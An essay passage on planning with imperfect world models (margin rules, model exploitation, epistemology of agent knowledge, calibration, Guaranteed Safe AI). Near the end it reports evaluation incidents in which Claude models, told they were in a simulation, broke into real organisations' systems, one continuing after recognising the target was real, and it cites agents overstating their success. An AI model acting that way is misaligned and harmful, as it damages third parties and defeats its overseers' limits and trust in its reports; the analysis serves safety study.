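An option can fail this test and still be dominant. If rain slows all traffic more than Ragnar expects, the lift and the bus may both be worth a point less than his table shows, but the lift would still be better by the same amount. Only errors that affect the difference between two options can change their order, and the rule allows for the case where the table overrates one option and underrates the other.

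The margin rule covers only the cells in the table. Suppose that Ragnar's model has learned from journeys in mild weather, and that its predictions for rainy and dry mornings are exactly right, so ε is 0. Suppose also that the lift now leads by 50 in both columns. If there is a 1 per cent chance of an ice storm in which the lift is 10,000 points worse than the bus, the lift's expected advantage is

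0.99 × 50 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −50.5.

With a lead of 500 the lift would have the higher expected value again, but a loss of 50,000 in the ice storm would put it behind once more. A large enough loss outside the listed columns can outweigh any lead within them.

A limit on how bad outcomes can be would help. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the reward at each step lies between 0 and some maximum. If a whole run is always worth between 0 and 100, overlooking an outcome with a probability of 1 per cent changes an option's expected return by at most 1 point. The paper also assumes that the model and the world share the same set of states. The model may wrongly give an ice storm a probability of 0, but the ice storm must already be in the set, as in Goldschmidt's theorem.

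### Fifty against forty-five

Zhu and colleagues use a choice between two actions, each with some chance of winning a prize, to show how small an error can reverse a ranking. Here ε is now an error in a probability, not in the value of a cell. Let the prize be 100 and ε be 0.1.

| | True chance of winning | True value | Chance in the model | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 50 | 0.50 | 50 |
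| B | 0.45 | 45 | 0.55 | 55 |

The planner chooses B and loses 5 points on average. It can make the same mistake with a more accurate model. B leads by 50ε in the model and trails by 50ε in the world, so with an ε of 0.001 the planner would still choose B but lose only 0.05 points on average. Two options can be arbitrarily close in value, so only a perfectly accurate model guarantees that every ranking is correct.

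The same probabilities can create a false appearance of dominance. Suppose, as an addition to the example, that one random number between 0 and 100 settles both actions, and that an action wins if the number is below its percentage chance:

| | Below 45 | 45 to 50 | 50 to 55 | Above 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B in the world | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B in the model | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

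A weakly dominates B in the world, but the model shows B weakly dominating A. The model's row for B is correct in columns with a total probability of 90 per cent and wrong by the whole prize in the other two columns.

For expected returns, Zhu and colleagues prove a version of the margin rule that gives each option its own error bound. Write *J* for an option's true expected return, *Ĵ* for its expected return in the model, and *e* for a limit on the gap between them. Then

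*J*(B) − *J*(A) ≥ *Ĵ*(B) − *Ĵ*(A) − *e*(B) − *e*(A).

So B's predicted lead has to exceed the sum of the two bounds. For each policy, *e* is the total of two errors added up at every step as the policy runs in the real world. The first is the error in the predicted reward. The second is the error in the probabilities of what happens next, multiplied by the difference between the best and worst predicted values of what could follow. Total variation distance measures the error in the probabilities. It is the largest difference, across all events, between an event's probability in the model and its probability in the real world.

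In the example, *e*(A) is 0 and *e*(B) is 0.1 × 100, or 10. B's predicted lead is only 5, so the planner shouldn't rely on it. But failing the test doesn't show that B is worse, because B would also have failed if the model had underrated it by 10.

Both bounds are needed. Suppose two actions are actually worth 20 and 0, and the model values both at 10. A planner that breaks the tie by choosing the worse action loses 20 points, the sum of the model's two 10-point errors.

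Small errors add up over long plans. If rewards are at most 1 per step, the model's rewards are exact, and its probabilities are off by at most 0.01 at every step, then *e* is at most 0.01 × *H*(*H* − 1)/2 for a plan of *H* steps. With 10 steps this is 0.45, so a lead of more than 0.9 is safe. With 40 steps it is 7.8, so the lead must exceed 15.6 to be safe, and the largest possible return is 40.

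### Why a certificate covers one comparison

Evidence that a model is accurate enough for one comparison may not show that it is accurate enough for another. In a second example from Zhu and colleagues, again with a prize of 100 and an ε of 0.1, an agent can choose X, Y or Z. It has established that X wins 25 per cent of the time and Z 75 per cent, but only that Y wins between 20 and 30 per cent of the time. The model's estimate for Y is 30 per cent, but the true figure is 20.

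Switching from X to Z gains 50 points in every world that fits the evidence, so the evidence guarantees that gain. Switching from X to Y gains 5 points in the model but loses 5 in the real world. The guarantee for Z can't be used to judge the switch to Y, because it holds whatever Y's chance of winning is.

Tests of a policy have the same limitation. If a robot never turned left during its trials, they provide no direct evidence about turning left, even if the model predicted everything else well. Zhu and colleagues can extend a certificate to a new policy if it stays close to the tested one, or if the tested policy visited the same situations and took the same actions often enough. Otherwise the new policy needs its own evidence.

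An agent can't always get this evidence by watching its own failures. Suppose an agent has three actions but considers only two of them, and its model predicts a reward of 0 for everything. It breaks the tie in favour of one action, takes it every time and receives nothing. If the other action it considered would have earned a reward, the failure comes from the model. If only the action it never considered would have earned one, the failure comes from its narrow search. Zhu and colleagues prove that, because the record is the same in both cases, nobody can use it to tell them apart more reliably than by tossing a coin. The model is always right about the action the agent takes, so the agent has to try something else to discover its mistake, like the agent that never takes the $10.

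### Testing the margin rule

The method that Zhu and colleagues propose considers one change of plan at a time. The agent compares a candidate with a reference option and adopts it only if

predicted lead − bound on model error − bound on sampling error > 0.

Sampling error arises because the agent estimates the lead from a limited number of rollouts. If the lead exceeds the sampling error but not the sampling and model errors combined, the agent collects more evidence about the model. If the lead doesn't exceed the sampling error, the agent sets the candidate aside.

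The agent still needs a bound on the model error. In a small world, it can find one by trying every action in every state many times. It needs to do this only once, because the bound covers all later comparisons, including those it chooses after seeing the results. In larger settings, it can collect earlier decisions whose true error it knows, and set the bound so that the error on a new decision exceeds it with a probability of, say, at most 5 per cent. This second method works only if new decisions resemble the earlier ones.

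The 5 per cent is also a share of all the decisions the agent considers, not just of the candidates it adopts. If it adopts one candidate in ten, up to half of the adopted candidates could be mistakes without breaking the guarantee.

The number of observations needed to certify that one option is better than another grows with the inverse square of the better option's true lead, so halving the lead quadruples the number required.

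Zhu and colleagues first tested the method in simulated worlds with 16 states and four actions, where they could calculate the true returns. Over 11,520 requests, adopting every candidate with a positive predicted lead did harm in 5.10 per cent of cases, compared with 0.30 per cent under the margin rule. In a separate test with 200 comparisons, one shared audit used 664 observations, while a fresh audit for each comparison would have used 350,400. The strictest certificates sometimes rejected every candidate when there was little evidence.

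Zhu and colleagues then tried the rule on language models that call software tools. An agent wrote a tool call, and the world model, Qwen-AgentWorld, proposed a revision and predicted its consequences. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the agent, the average success rate on three benchmarks was 63.46 per cent without revisions and 50.81 per cent when the agent accepted every revision. With the margin rule, the rate was 91.62 per cent, compared with 80.05 per cent for the best competing rule. When they removed the margin rule's allowance for model error, its success rate fell to 87.31 per cent.

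These results suggest that the allowance for error is useful in practice, and that a world model can do more harm than good if an agent always follows it. But the test was favourable to the rule, because the new requests were similar to those used to set its error bounds. Zhu and colleagues set the bounds using a fifth of each benchmark, including the correct answers, and tested the rule on the rest. They don't claim that the formal guarantee for small worlds extends to these benchmarks.

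### How a search finds the model's mistakes

The more options a planner compares, the more opportunities it has to be misled. Suppose a hundred plans are all worth 50, and the model overrates or underrates each by 10 with equal probability. The average error is close to zero, but the plan that looks best will almost certainly be one the model overrates, so the planner will expect 60 and get 50. If another plan is really worth 55 and the model predicts this exactly, the planner will pass it over.

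In model exploitation, planning finds actions that look good only because the world model is wrong about them. An ordinary search for the highest predicted value favours such actions, even if the agent isn't looking for errors.

A bound on the error of every prediction also applies to the plan this search selects. If no prediction is off by more than 10, a plan predicted to be worth 60 is worth at least 50, even if the planner chose it from a million others. An average error of 10 doesn't guarantee this, because the chosen plan's error may be much larger than average.

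According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), roboticists in the 1990s already had trouble with controllers that worked in simulation but not in reality. The phrase "model exploitation" became established for this problem after papers by Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018 and by Janner and colleagues in 2019.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* turns the idea into a definition about rankings. A model is exploitable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

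*J*(π) > *J*(π′) and *Ĵ*(π′) > *Ĵ*(π).

In other words, π is better than π′ in the world but worse in the model. Actions A and B form such a pair. The definition requires only that a pair like this exists, whether or not the planner ever compares the two.

The main theorem concerns worlds with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which every state is reachable and later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The model has the right rewards but may have the wrong probabilities for what happens next. The set of policies must contain an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. Under these conditions, the model is exploitable unless all the policies rank exactly the same in the model as in the world. The only other exception is the trivial case in which all the policies have the same value in the model or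 in the world.

The proof uses small changes to a policy. If a small change raises the policy's value in the world but lowers it in the model, the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If no small change does this, the two values must rise and fall together everywhere, and the proof shows that the two rankings are then identical.

This theorem is less alarming than the paper's title suggests. If a model's ranking differs from the true one, the two must disagree about at least one pair of policies. The theorem adds that they must put at least one pair in opposite orders, rather than differ only over ties. It doesn't show that the reversal is large or that a planner will encounter it. But it applies even to the set of all policies whose value is within some fixed distance of the best, so a designer can't rule out reversals by considering only good policies.

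### Orderings of policies and dominance

The theorem doesn't apply to a finite list of options, such as the lift and the bus, because such a list contains no open set. For finite lists, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves open which conditions guarantee that some model's ranking differs from the true one without reversing any pair. It shows by example that some natural conditions are not enough. In the example, an agent moves between two states and starts in either with equal probability. One policy earns 1 point per step in both states, another earns it only in the first state, and a third earns nothing. The three policies rank in the same order under every possible set of transition probabilities, so no model's ranking can differ from the true one.

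In this very favourable case, the policy that earns a point in both states beats the policy that never earns anything, however the agent moves between them. If we treat each possible set of transition probabilities as a column, the first policy strictly dominates the second. The planner needs to be right about the rewards, but its predictions of the next state can be completely wrong. A dominance argument can therefore require less accuracy than a comparison of expected returns, provided the columns cover everything the model might have got wrong.

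In other cases the two standards are less closely related. If B's true expected return is lower than A's, then B can't dominate A, whatever the agent's table shows. But even if the agent correctly ranks A and B by expected return, the higher-ranked option may not dominate the other, as Ragnar's mornings with roadworks showed.

Exploitability also concerns a whole set of policies, while a dominance argument may compare only two. A model could misrank thousands of pairs that Ragnar will never consider and still rank the lift and the bus correctly.

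### How far ahead a planner can look

Small reversals may not matter in practice, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines a weaker standard. A model is ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one is better by more than ε in the world and the other is better by more than ε in the model.

The test for this relies on the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002. The lemma limits how far a policy's value in an inaccurate model can be from its true value, and Lobel and Parr proved its tightest form in 2024. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that δ is the largest error in the model's probabilities for any action in any state. Write *h* for the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps that the planner takes into account. If each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before, *h* is 1/(1 − γ). Then

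|*J*(π) − *Ĵ*(π)| ≤ *h* − *h*/(1 + (*h* − 1)δ).

With a horizon of 11 and a δ of 0.01, the limit is 11 − 11/1.1, or 1. The errors for two policies then add up to at most 2, so the model cannot predict that one policy leads by more than 1 when the other actually leads by more than 1. By the same arithmetic as in the margin rule, a predicted lead of more than 2 must be real. A planner that acts on a predicted lead between 1 and 2 might choose the worse policy, but it would lose at most 1.

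Solving for *h* gives the longest horizon at which the guarantee holds:

*H*(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

If the designer tolerates reversals of up to 1, a δ of 0.01 allows a horizon of 11, and a δ of 0.0001 allows a horizon of 101. Making the model a hundred times more accurate lets the planner look only about nine times as far ahead.

The limit can't be improved without further assumptions. For example, an agent may have one action that keeps it in a state where it earns a point per step, and another that has a 1 per cent chance each time of moving it permanently to a state where it earns nothing. Over 11 steps, always taking the safe action is worth 11 points and always taking the risky one is worth about 10.5, but a model that confuses the two actions swaps these values. An error of only 1 per cent at each step therefore makes the model rank the risky action about half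 a point above the safe one.

### Convincing videos and good decisions

The simulation lemma uses the largest error anywhere, but a model that learns from recordings is usually much better at predicting common actions than rare ones. Kim and colleagues therefore measure how well the training data cover the planner's decisions, which they call support. They want to limit the planner's regret, the expected value it loses by not taking the best action. Their bound, from an earlier paper of theirs, is

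Reg(π) ≤ ε‖α\* − α‖ + (predicted value of the best actions − predicted value of the planner's actions).

Here, "the best actions" means the actions that are best in reality. If the planner always takes the action that looks best in the model, the bracket can't be positive, and the regret depends on the first term. In that term, ε is a kind of average error over the recorded data, after subtracting any error that all the actions share. The weight α measures how often the planner takes an action relative to how often it appears in the recordings, and α\* is the same measure for the best actions.

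The difference between these weights determines how much the model's error matters. Suppose one of two actions is always best and the planner always takes the other. If each action makes up half of the recordings, the multiplier is 2, as in the margin rule. If one makes up 99 per cent and the other 1 per cent, the multiplier is about 10, so the planner needs a model five times as accurate for the same assurance.

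Since nobody knows the best actions in advance, Kim and colleagues compare the planner with each fixed action *b* instead. To calculate the certificate for *b*, they multiply the estimated error by the difference in weights and subtract the result from the planner's predicted lead over *b*. A model passes if the certificate is above −τ for every *b*, where τ is the loss the designer will accept.

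This version shows only that the planner does about as well as an agent that takes the same action in every scene, so a planner could pass and still choose badly in many scenes. Kim and colleagues also have a version for single decisions, but it checks only actions with enough support in the data, so a rarely recorded action could still have been better.

Their full method, CURE, uses the certificate to decide how to improve a model. When a model fails for lack of support, the agent records new examples of the missing actions. If the recordings contain a few examples of a rare action, training can give them more weight. When options are too close to separate, which under the margin rule means within 2ε of the leader, the agent runs more rollouts. But because ε is an average here, a lead of more than 2ε doesn't guarantee that the ranking is right in a particular scene.

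Kim and colleagues tested CURE on tasks such as kicking a ball in gusty wind, moving a robot arm and pushing blocks across a table. They scaled regret so that the best available action scores 0 and a random action scores 1 on average. In simulated block-pushing, the 22 per cent of decisions that passed the certificate had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. When the same share of decisions was selected by how closely the generated videos matched the real ones, pixel by pixel, the selected decisions were worse than the rest, with a regret of 0.49 compared with 0.26.

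Considering more candidates can't help much if the model is wrong about most of them. In the experiments, raising the number of candidates from 16 to 128 reduced one model's regret from 0.39 to 0.18 when 5 per cent of the recordings departed from the usual action. When only 0.5 per cent did, the standard model's regret went from 0.75 to 0.77.

At this lowest level of support, CURE had an average regret of 0.39 across four tasks, compared with 0.69 for a standard model. Without the step that collects new recordings, CURE's regret was 0.60, so most of the improvement came from new evidence about the missing actions. The results for real robot videos are less direct, because a separate model had to score the outcomes of actions the robot didn't take.

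### Which errors matter

In one robot arm scene that Kim and colleagues describe, a standard model generates a sharp video of the tip reaching its target, but the arm misses when it carries out the movement. After CURE, the model generates a blurred arm with ghostly outlines, and the planner chooses the best movement available.

Zhu and colleagues give an extreme example of this contrast, in which each action leads to a state with two features and only one affects the reward. The model gives the right probabilities for that feature but is always wrong about the other. It therefore never predicts the complete state correctly, and its total variation distance from the world is 1, the largest possible. Yet it gives every policy the right value. This error leaves the ranking unchanged because it concerns only the feature that doesn't affect the reward, whereas the earlier error of 0.1 reversed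 the order of A and B because it concerned B's chance of winning.

Ragnar's model therefore only has to be accurate about whatever could change the ranking of the lift and the bus. It can be wrong about the colour of the bus, or about every journey he isn't considering. A planner that searches through thousands of plans benefits less from this. It can't identify which predictions need to be accurate until it has found the plan that looks best, and that plan may look best because a prediction was wrong.

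## Can an AI agent know that a world model it cannot check is accurate?

Verifying a world model means checking it against something that doesn't depend on the model. Most planning agents can do this only in part. They can compare a prediction with what happened after they acted, but this covers only the action they took, and it comes too late for that decision. Many philosophers think, however, that knowing something doesn't require being able to verify it. Most people know that the Earth is billions of years old, for example, though hardly any of them could check. If these philosophers are right, an agent that can't fully verify its outcome table might still know that the table is accurate.

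### A van with new brake pads

Suppose an AI agent drives a delivery van, and its world model has learned the van's stopping distance from years of journeys. On Monday the agent correctly predicts that the van would stop within 30 metres if it braked now. That night a garage fits cheaper brake pads, which lengthen the stopping distance to 45 metres, and nobody tells the agent. On Tuesday it makes the same prediction on the same street. By luck, a road crew has just laid a surface with more grip, which makes up for the weaker brakes, so the prediction is correct again.

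Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the theory its best-known form in 1979. The believer doesn't need to know that the process is reliable or be able to show that it is. So on Monday the agent can know the stopping distance without being able to verify its model. On Tuesday it doesn't know the distance, because with the new pads the model is wrong on almost every other street.

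The generality problem, a well-known difficulty for reliabilists, is especially serious for agents that plan. Any belief results from many processes, some broad and some narrow, and these can differ in reliability. Suppose a model is right about 99 per cent of plans and wildly overrates the rest. If an agent uses it to compare 1,000 plans, the model will almost certainly overrate some of them, and one of these will rank first. The model is then right about most plans but nearly always wrong about the ones the agent chooses. The narrower process, predicting the results of chosen plans, matters more because the agent acts on those plans. Good average accuracy therefore doesn't show that the agent knows what its plan will lead to.

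Other philosophers, including Ernest Sosa and Duncan Pritchard, have proposed a safety condition, which says roughly that a belief is knowledge only if the believer could not easily have been wrong forming a belief in the same way. Tuesday's belief is unsafe, because the road crew could easily have been working somewhere else. Monday's belief is safe if the brakes could not easily have been different. But suppose the garage had tossed a coin on Sunday night to decide whether to change the pads then. Even if it left the old pads on and nothing about the van changed, the agent would not know the stopping distance on Monday.

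In an abstract published by UC Irvine (2026), the philosopher Nikolaj Pedersen applies the safety condition to beliefs that people form by relying on AI. He argues that many of these beliefs are not knowledge even when they are true. Part of his evidence is that image classifiers can mislabel a picture after pixel changes that no human can see. One could reply that such changes are unlikely unless somebody makes them on purpose, so perhaps a classifier could not easily have been wrong about an ordinary photograph. This reply works less well for a planner, because model exploitation can happen even when nobody is trying to make the model err.

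Internalists think a believer also needs grounds that she can access by reflection. Laurence BonJour's example is Norman, who is reliably clairvoyant but has no evidence for or against his having this power. Norman finds himself believing, correctly, that the president is in New York. BonJour thinks this belief is irrational because, from Norman's own point of view, it is only a hunch.

If the van's agent only receives the figure of 30 metres from its model, it is in Norman's position on both days. If it can also consult a log of its past predictions and the distances its sensors measured, it has grounds for its belief on Monday. It has the same grounds on Tuesday, because the log contains no stops with the new pads. An internalist would therefore call both beliefs justified, but would still deny that Tuesday's belief is knowledge, because it is a Gettier case.

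| | Monday: old pads | Tuesday: new pads, right by luck |
|---|---|---|
| Reliabilist | Knows | Doesn't know |
| Safety | Knows, unless the pads could easily have been different | Doesn't know |
| Internalist, agent has no log | Doesn't know | Doesn't know |
| Internalist, agent has a log | Knows | Justified, but doesn't know |

All the accounts agree that the agent lacks knowledge on Tuesday. So an unnoticed change can leave an agent without knowledge on every account, while being unable to check its model does so only on some. Like Ragnar with his stuck app, the agent has the same information on both days, so it can't use the difference between them to decide what to do.

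### Do present systems have beliefs?

An agent can't know the stopping distance unless it has a belief about it, and a figure computed by a model isn't obviously a belief. Interpretationists use a fairly undemanding test, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether beliefs are useful in this way for predicting what language models do. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 questions. Three asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision that depended on it.

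Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

logit P(yes) = α + β logit(*z*),

where logit(*x*) is the logarithm of the odds *x*/(1 − *x*), and β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. If a model has something like a belief about a case, an observer should be able to infer *z* from some of its answers and predict the others.

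This worked well for the most capable models. The predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a measure of how well they ranked cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the best models, the answer to a single question about probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were much less predictable.

Smolin and Wilder also described the same decision in different ways. A bet that gains nine points or loses one is worth taking if the chance of winning is above 10 per cent. The same threshold applies if a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they examined most closely, used nearly the same threshold under each description. Weaker models often bet only at a higher probability. Such a model could assign one probability to a column of its table and then choose as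 though the probability were different.

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept these results and still deny that the models have beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also takes prediction as its test but is more doubtful about applying it, because changing the context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and models often treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that irrelevant evidence lowered both the confidence and the accuracy of language models, although a Bayesian would ignore it. Defenders can answer that people are inconsistent too. Smolin and Wilder note that people's choices also depend on how a question is framed, and nobody infers from this that people have no beliefs.

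It is also unclear who or what has the belief. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and then asked for a probability. About half the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which reasoning came before. If an agent could easily have reasoned differently and reached the opposite conclusion, its belief isn't safe, even if it is true. How often this happens depends on the size of the variation, not just its source.

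These experiments concern belief, and a predictable belief may be false or unfounded. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, compared definitions from epistemology with how researchers talk about what language models know, and found gaps and inconsistencies in the researchers' usage. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, ask whether the models have justified true beliefs or, if not, some other kind of knowledge. A 2025 article by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues, cited in *Assertion and Belief* (2026), is titled *Language Models Cannot Reliably Distinguish Belief from Knowledge and Fact*. If that is right, a language model can't reliably apply the knowledge requirement to itself. It might still know things, as small children do before they understand what knowledge is.

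### Is there a coherent world model?

An agent could have a belief about each case without having a world model that connects them. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cites evidence for and against world models in language models. Researchers have found representations of game positions and geographical coordinates inside these models, but have also found that the models fail at causal reasoning over several steps and lose track of how a situation has changed.

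There is also a theoretical argument that capable agents must have world models. According to Zhu and colleagues, a result in *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) implies that if an agent can carry out a general range of multi-step tasks, one can recover knowledge of how its environment works from the agent. This is a good reason to expect a capable agent to have a world model, but a weaker reason to expect that model to be accurate about situations unlike those in which the agent has succeeded.

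Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, asked five language models to write down their world models. Given a description of a situation, each language model had to list who was involved, what each of them could do and how likely each result was. Djaffal and colleagues had written reference models of nine simple games for comparison, and each language model attempted each game three times, for a total of 135 attempts.

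All but one of the resulting world models passed an audit for internal errors, such as probabilities that didn't sum to one. But only 28 matched the reference exactly. Djaffal and colleagues also scored all the world models, including the exact matches, on coverage (how much of the reference they reproduced) and precision (how much of what they contained was in the reference), and combined the two as

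F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision).

The average score was 0.366 out of 1. The main error was adding structure that the reference didn't contain. Claude Opus 5 produced a valid model every time but an exact match only once in 27 attempts, while the older Llama 3.3 70B produced nine exact matches.

A low score doesn't show that a planner would choose badly, because the score falls when a model splits a state that the reference treats as one, which may do no harm. Djaffal and colleagues had also switched off the language models' step-by-step reasoning. But the results do show that checking a table for consistency is a poor way to find out whether it represents the right choice, since the probabilities in Ragnar's table could sum to one even if it described somebody else's journey to work.

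Language models also seem to do worse when they have less structure. *World Agent* (2026) tested eight models on keeping a simulated world running, which required carrying the consequences of each event forward. Their scores fell steadily as the researchers removed ready-made structure, and every model was weakest at checking causal relations. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, describes a similar pattern in planning. Most plans that succeed in the world model also succeed in the real environment when that environment is structured, but the share drops in open-ended environments unless the designers use some technique to keep the world model consistent with the real environment.

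In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) argues that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to infer safety, because mistakes can also enter through what the agent observes, what it remembers and how it carries out the action.

### Does stated confidence track success?

An agent with an inaccurate model could still be careful if it knew roughly how often it was wrong. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) compared AI agents' estimates of their own success with their results. In the worst case, a Gemini agent estimated its chance of success at 77 per cent on average after finishing its work, but it succeeded 22 per cent of the time. The best estimates tended to come from agents told to look for bugs in the finished work.

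Training can reduce this overconfidence. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), an agent attempted the same task many times in a text-based simulation of household chores. At each step it stated how confident it was that the attempt would succeed, and the training rewarded it for matching its confidence to the eventual result. Its expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it didn't become worse at the tasks.

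Most of the improvement came from the agent learning which tasks it would fail. It had more trouble predicting which of several attempts at the same task would fail. An agent like this could recognise that driving in snow is difficult for it but not know which cell of today's table is wrong.

An average gap of 0.12 would also be far too large for some decisions. When his colleague's tyres were bald, Ragnar needed odds of 5,000 to 1 against an ice storm, or a probability of about 0.9998 that there wouldn't be one. An agent whose confidence is right to within a tenth can't use it to establish such odds. Good calibration in a simulation is evidence about situations like the simulation. If the van's agent had learned to be 99 per cent confident with the old brake pads, it would have been equally confident with the new ones.

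### The models that thought they were in a simulation

Some researchers try to catch mistakes by checking each action before the agent carries it out. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a separate program that allows or refuses each action. The program sometimes refuses a valid action, but the agent can recover from a refusal and may not be able to recover from a harmful action. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) instead has the agent think of ways its intended action might be wrong and try to refute it. Its experiments suggest that agents have an "underused capacity" to recognise such mistakes, which implies that they often miss them unless prompted.

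Incidents that came to light in July 2026 show what can happen when agents don't check their world model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into fictional targets and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into the real systems of one of three organisations.

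A simplified table for the models' choice looks like this:

| | Target is simulated | Target is real |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Completes the exercise | Harms a real organisation |
| Stop | Fails the exercise | Does no harm |

If an agent deletes the right-hand column, continuing is the dominant option. At first all three models assumed that everything they could reach was part of the exercise, so they reasoned as if the column weren't there. They reacted differently when they came across signs that the targets were real.

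In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system it had entered was real, but it never stopped. In two of the runs, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet, and reasoned that its plan would then be unacceptable. But it concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the authorities that had certified its connections as secure, and partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The authorities and the date were both genuine. It never reconsidered, and its action affected 15 real systems. An internal research model noticed that a system it had entered belonged to an account unconnected to the exercise. It concluded that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

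Anthropic says that it and its partner could have tested every route to the internet beforehand and monitored the tests as they ran, but it doesn't list what the models could have checked. Its account does show that the models had some relevant evidence. The internal model found enough to change its conclusion without anyone's help. Anthropic also thinks the effort Mythos 5 had to make would probably have shown a human participant that this was no longer just an exercise.

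Anthropic describes the models as believing "arguably reasonably" that the real systems were simulated. This is plausible for the start of each run, because the people who set the test had given the models a false statement, and test designers often make simulated targets look realistic. At that stage the models resembled Ragnar on Wednesday, when his app was stuck and there was ice on the road. A reliabilist would also want to know how often such statements in prompts are true, and Anthropic doesn't say in how many runs this one was false.

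Mythos 5's later belief is harder to defend, because the model had thought of the correct explanation and rejected it on weak grounds. It took the current date as evidence that someone had staged the scene, but a model that learned about the world from older data may find the date surprising wherever it is. More likely, time had passed since its training and its picture of the world was out of date.

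Opus 4.7, by contrast, continued after recognising that its target was real, so a lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain its failure. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents that were not a controlled comparison, and says it is discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

### Proofs that depend on a world model

An alternative is to prove that an AI system is safe before letting it act. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose combining three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

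In probabilistic terms, the verifier might prove that the chance of harm according to the model, P_model(harm), is at most δ. If *d* is the total variation distance between the model's predictions for the whole run and what actually happens, then

P_world(harm) ≤ δ + *d*.

Suppose the proof limits the chance of harm to one in a million, but the model's probabilities could be off by one in a thousand. The real chance of harm could then be just over one in a thousand. A better proof would hardly lower this figure, because nearly all of it comes from the possible error in the model.

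In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal leaves the problem unsolved and has "just moved it around a bit", because its supporters now have to convince him that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would prefer them to spend their time working out directly what could go wrong. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the proposal, treats his talk as one of the two most substantive critiques.

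Defenders can answer that the model can allow a range of possibilities, as long as the truth is among them. For example, a model of the van could allow any stopping distance between 25 and 60 metres. If the agent provably always keeps a gap of more than 60 metres, it will be able to stop in time with either set of brake pads. But the proof wouldn't cover pads that needed 70 metres, and if the model allowed any distance at all, nobody could prove that the van could safely leave the depot. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that it is feasible to build models that are both broad enough to be right and narrow enough to be useful.

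Defenders also propose monitoring the environment for signs that the model is wrong, and switching the system to a safe mode if they appear. The same commenter thinks this is an excellent idea, but one that would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. Calling it pointless seems hasty, because the guarantee is conditional. If the guarantee holds only when the van can stop within 60 metres, it makes sense to measure the van's stopping distance. But the commenter is right that people who need the monitor are relying on something other than the proof.

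The best-funded test of the idea described here is a £59 million programme by ARIA, a British government research agency. ARIA has dropped a plan to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the programme. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and that he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also abandoned a second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical systems, though existing projects will run to completion.

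In the May 2026 revision of the *Safeguarded AI* programme thesis, Ammann, who now directs the programme, moves £18 million from training AI models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof. The programme originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper", but Ammann thinks timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme's first applications will be in cybersecurity, and it is due to finish at the end of 2027.

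A model of a program can be exact in a way that a model of a road can't. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) considers world models written as programs, which people can check against stated rules. If the program reproduces the rules exactly, any remaining error lies in the rules or in what the agent perceives. For example, a program could reproduce its braking rules exactly even though those rules assume the wrong brake pads. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes a research programme, not yet a finished system. Its agents would refine a learned model as they act and build a simpler one alongside it for proofs, so that they can detect and measure departures from what their designers specified.

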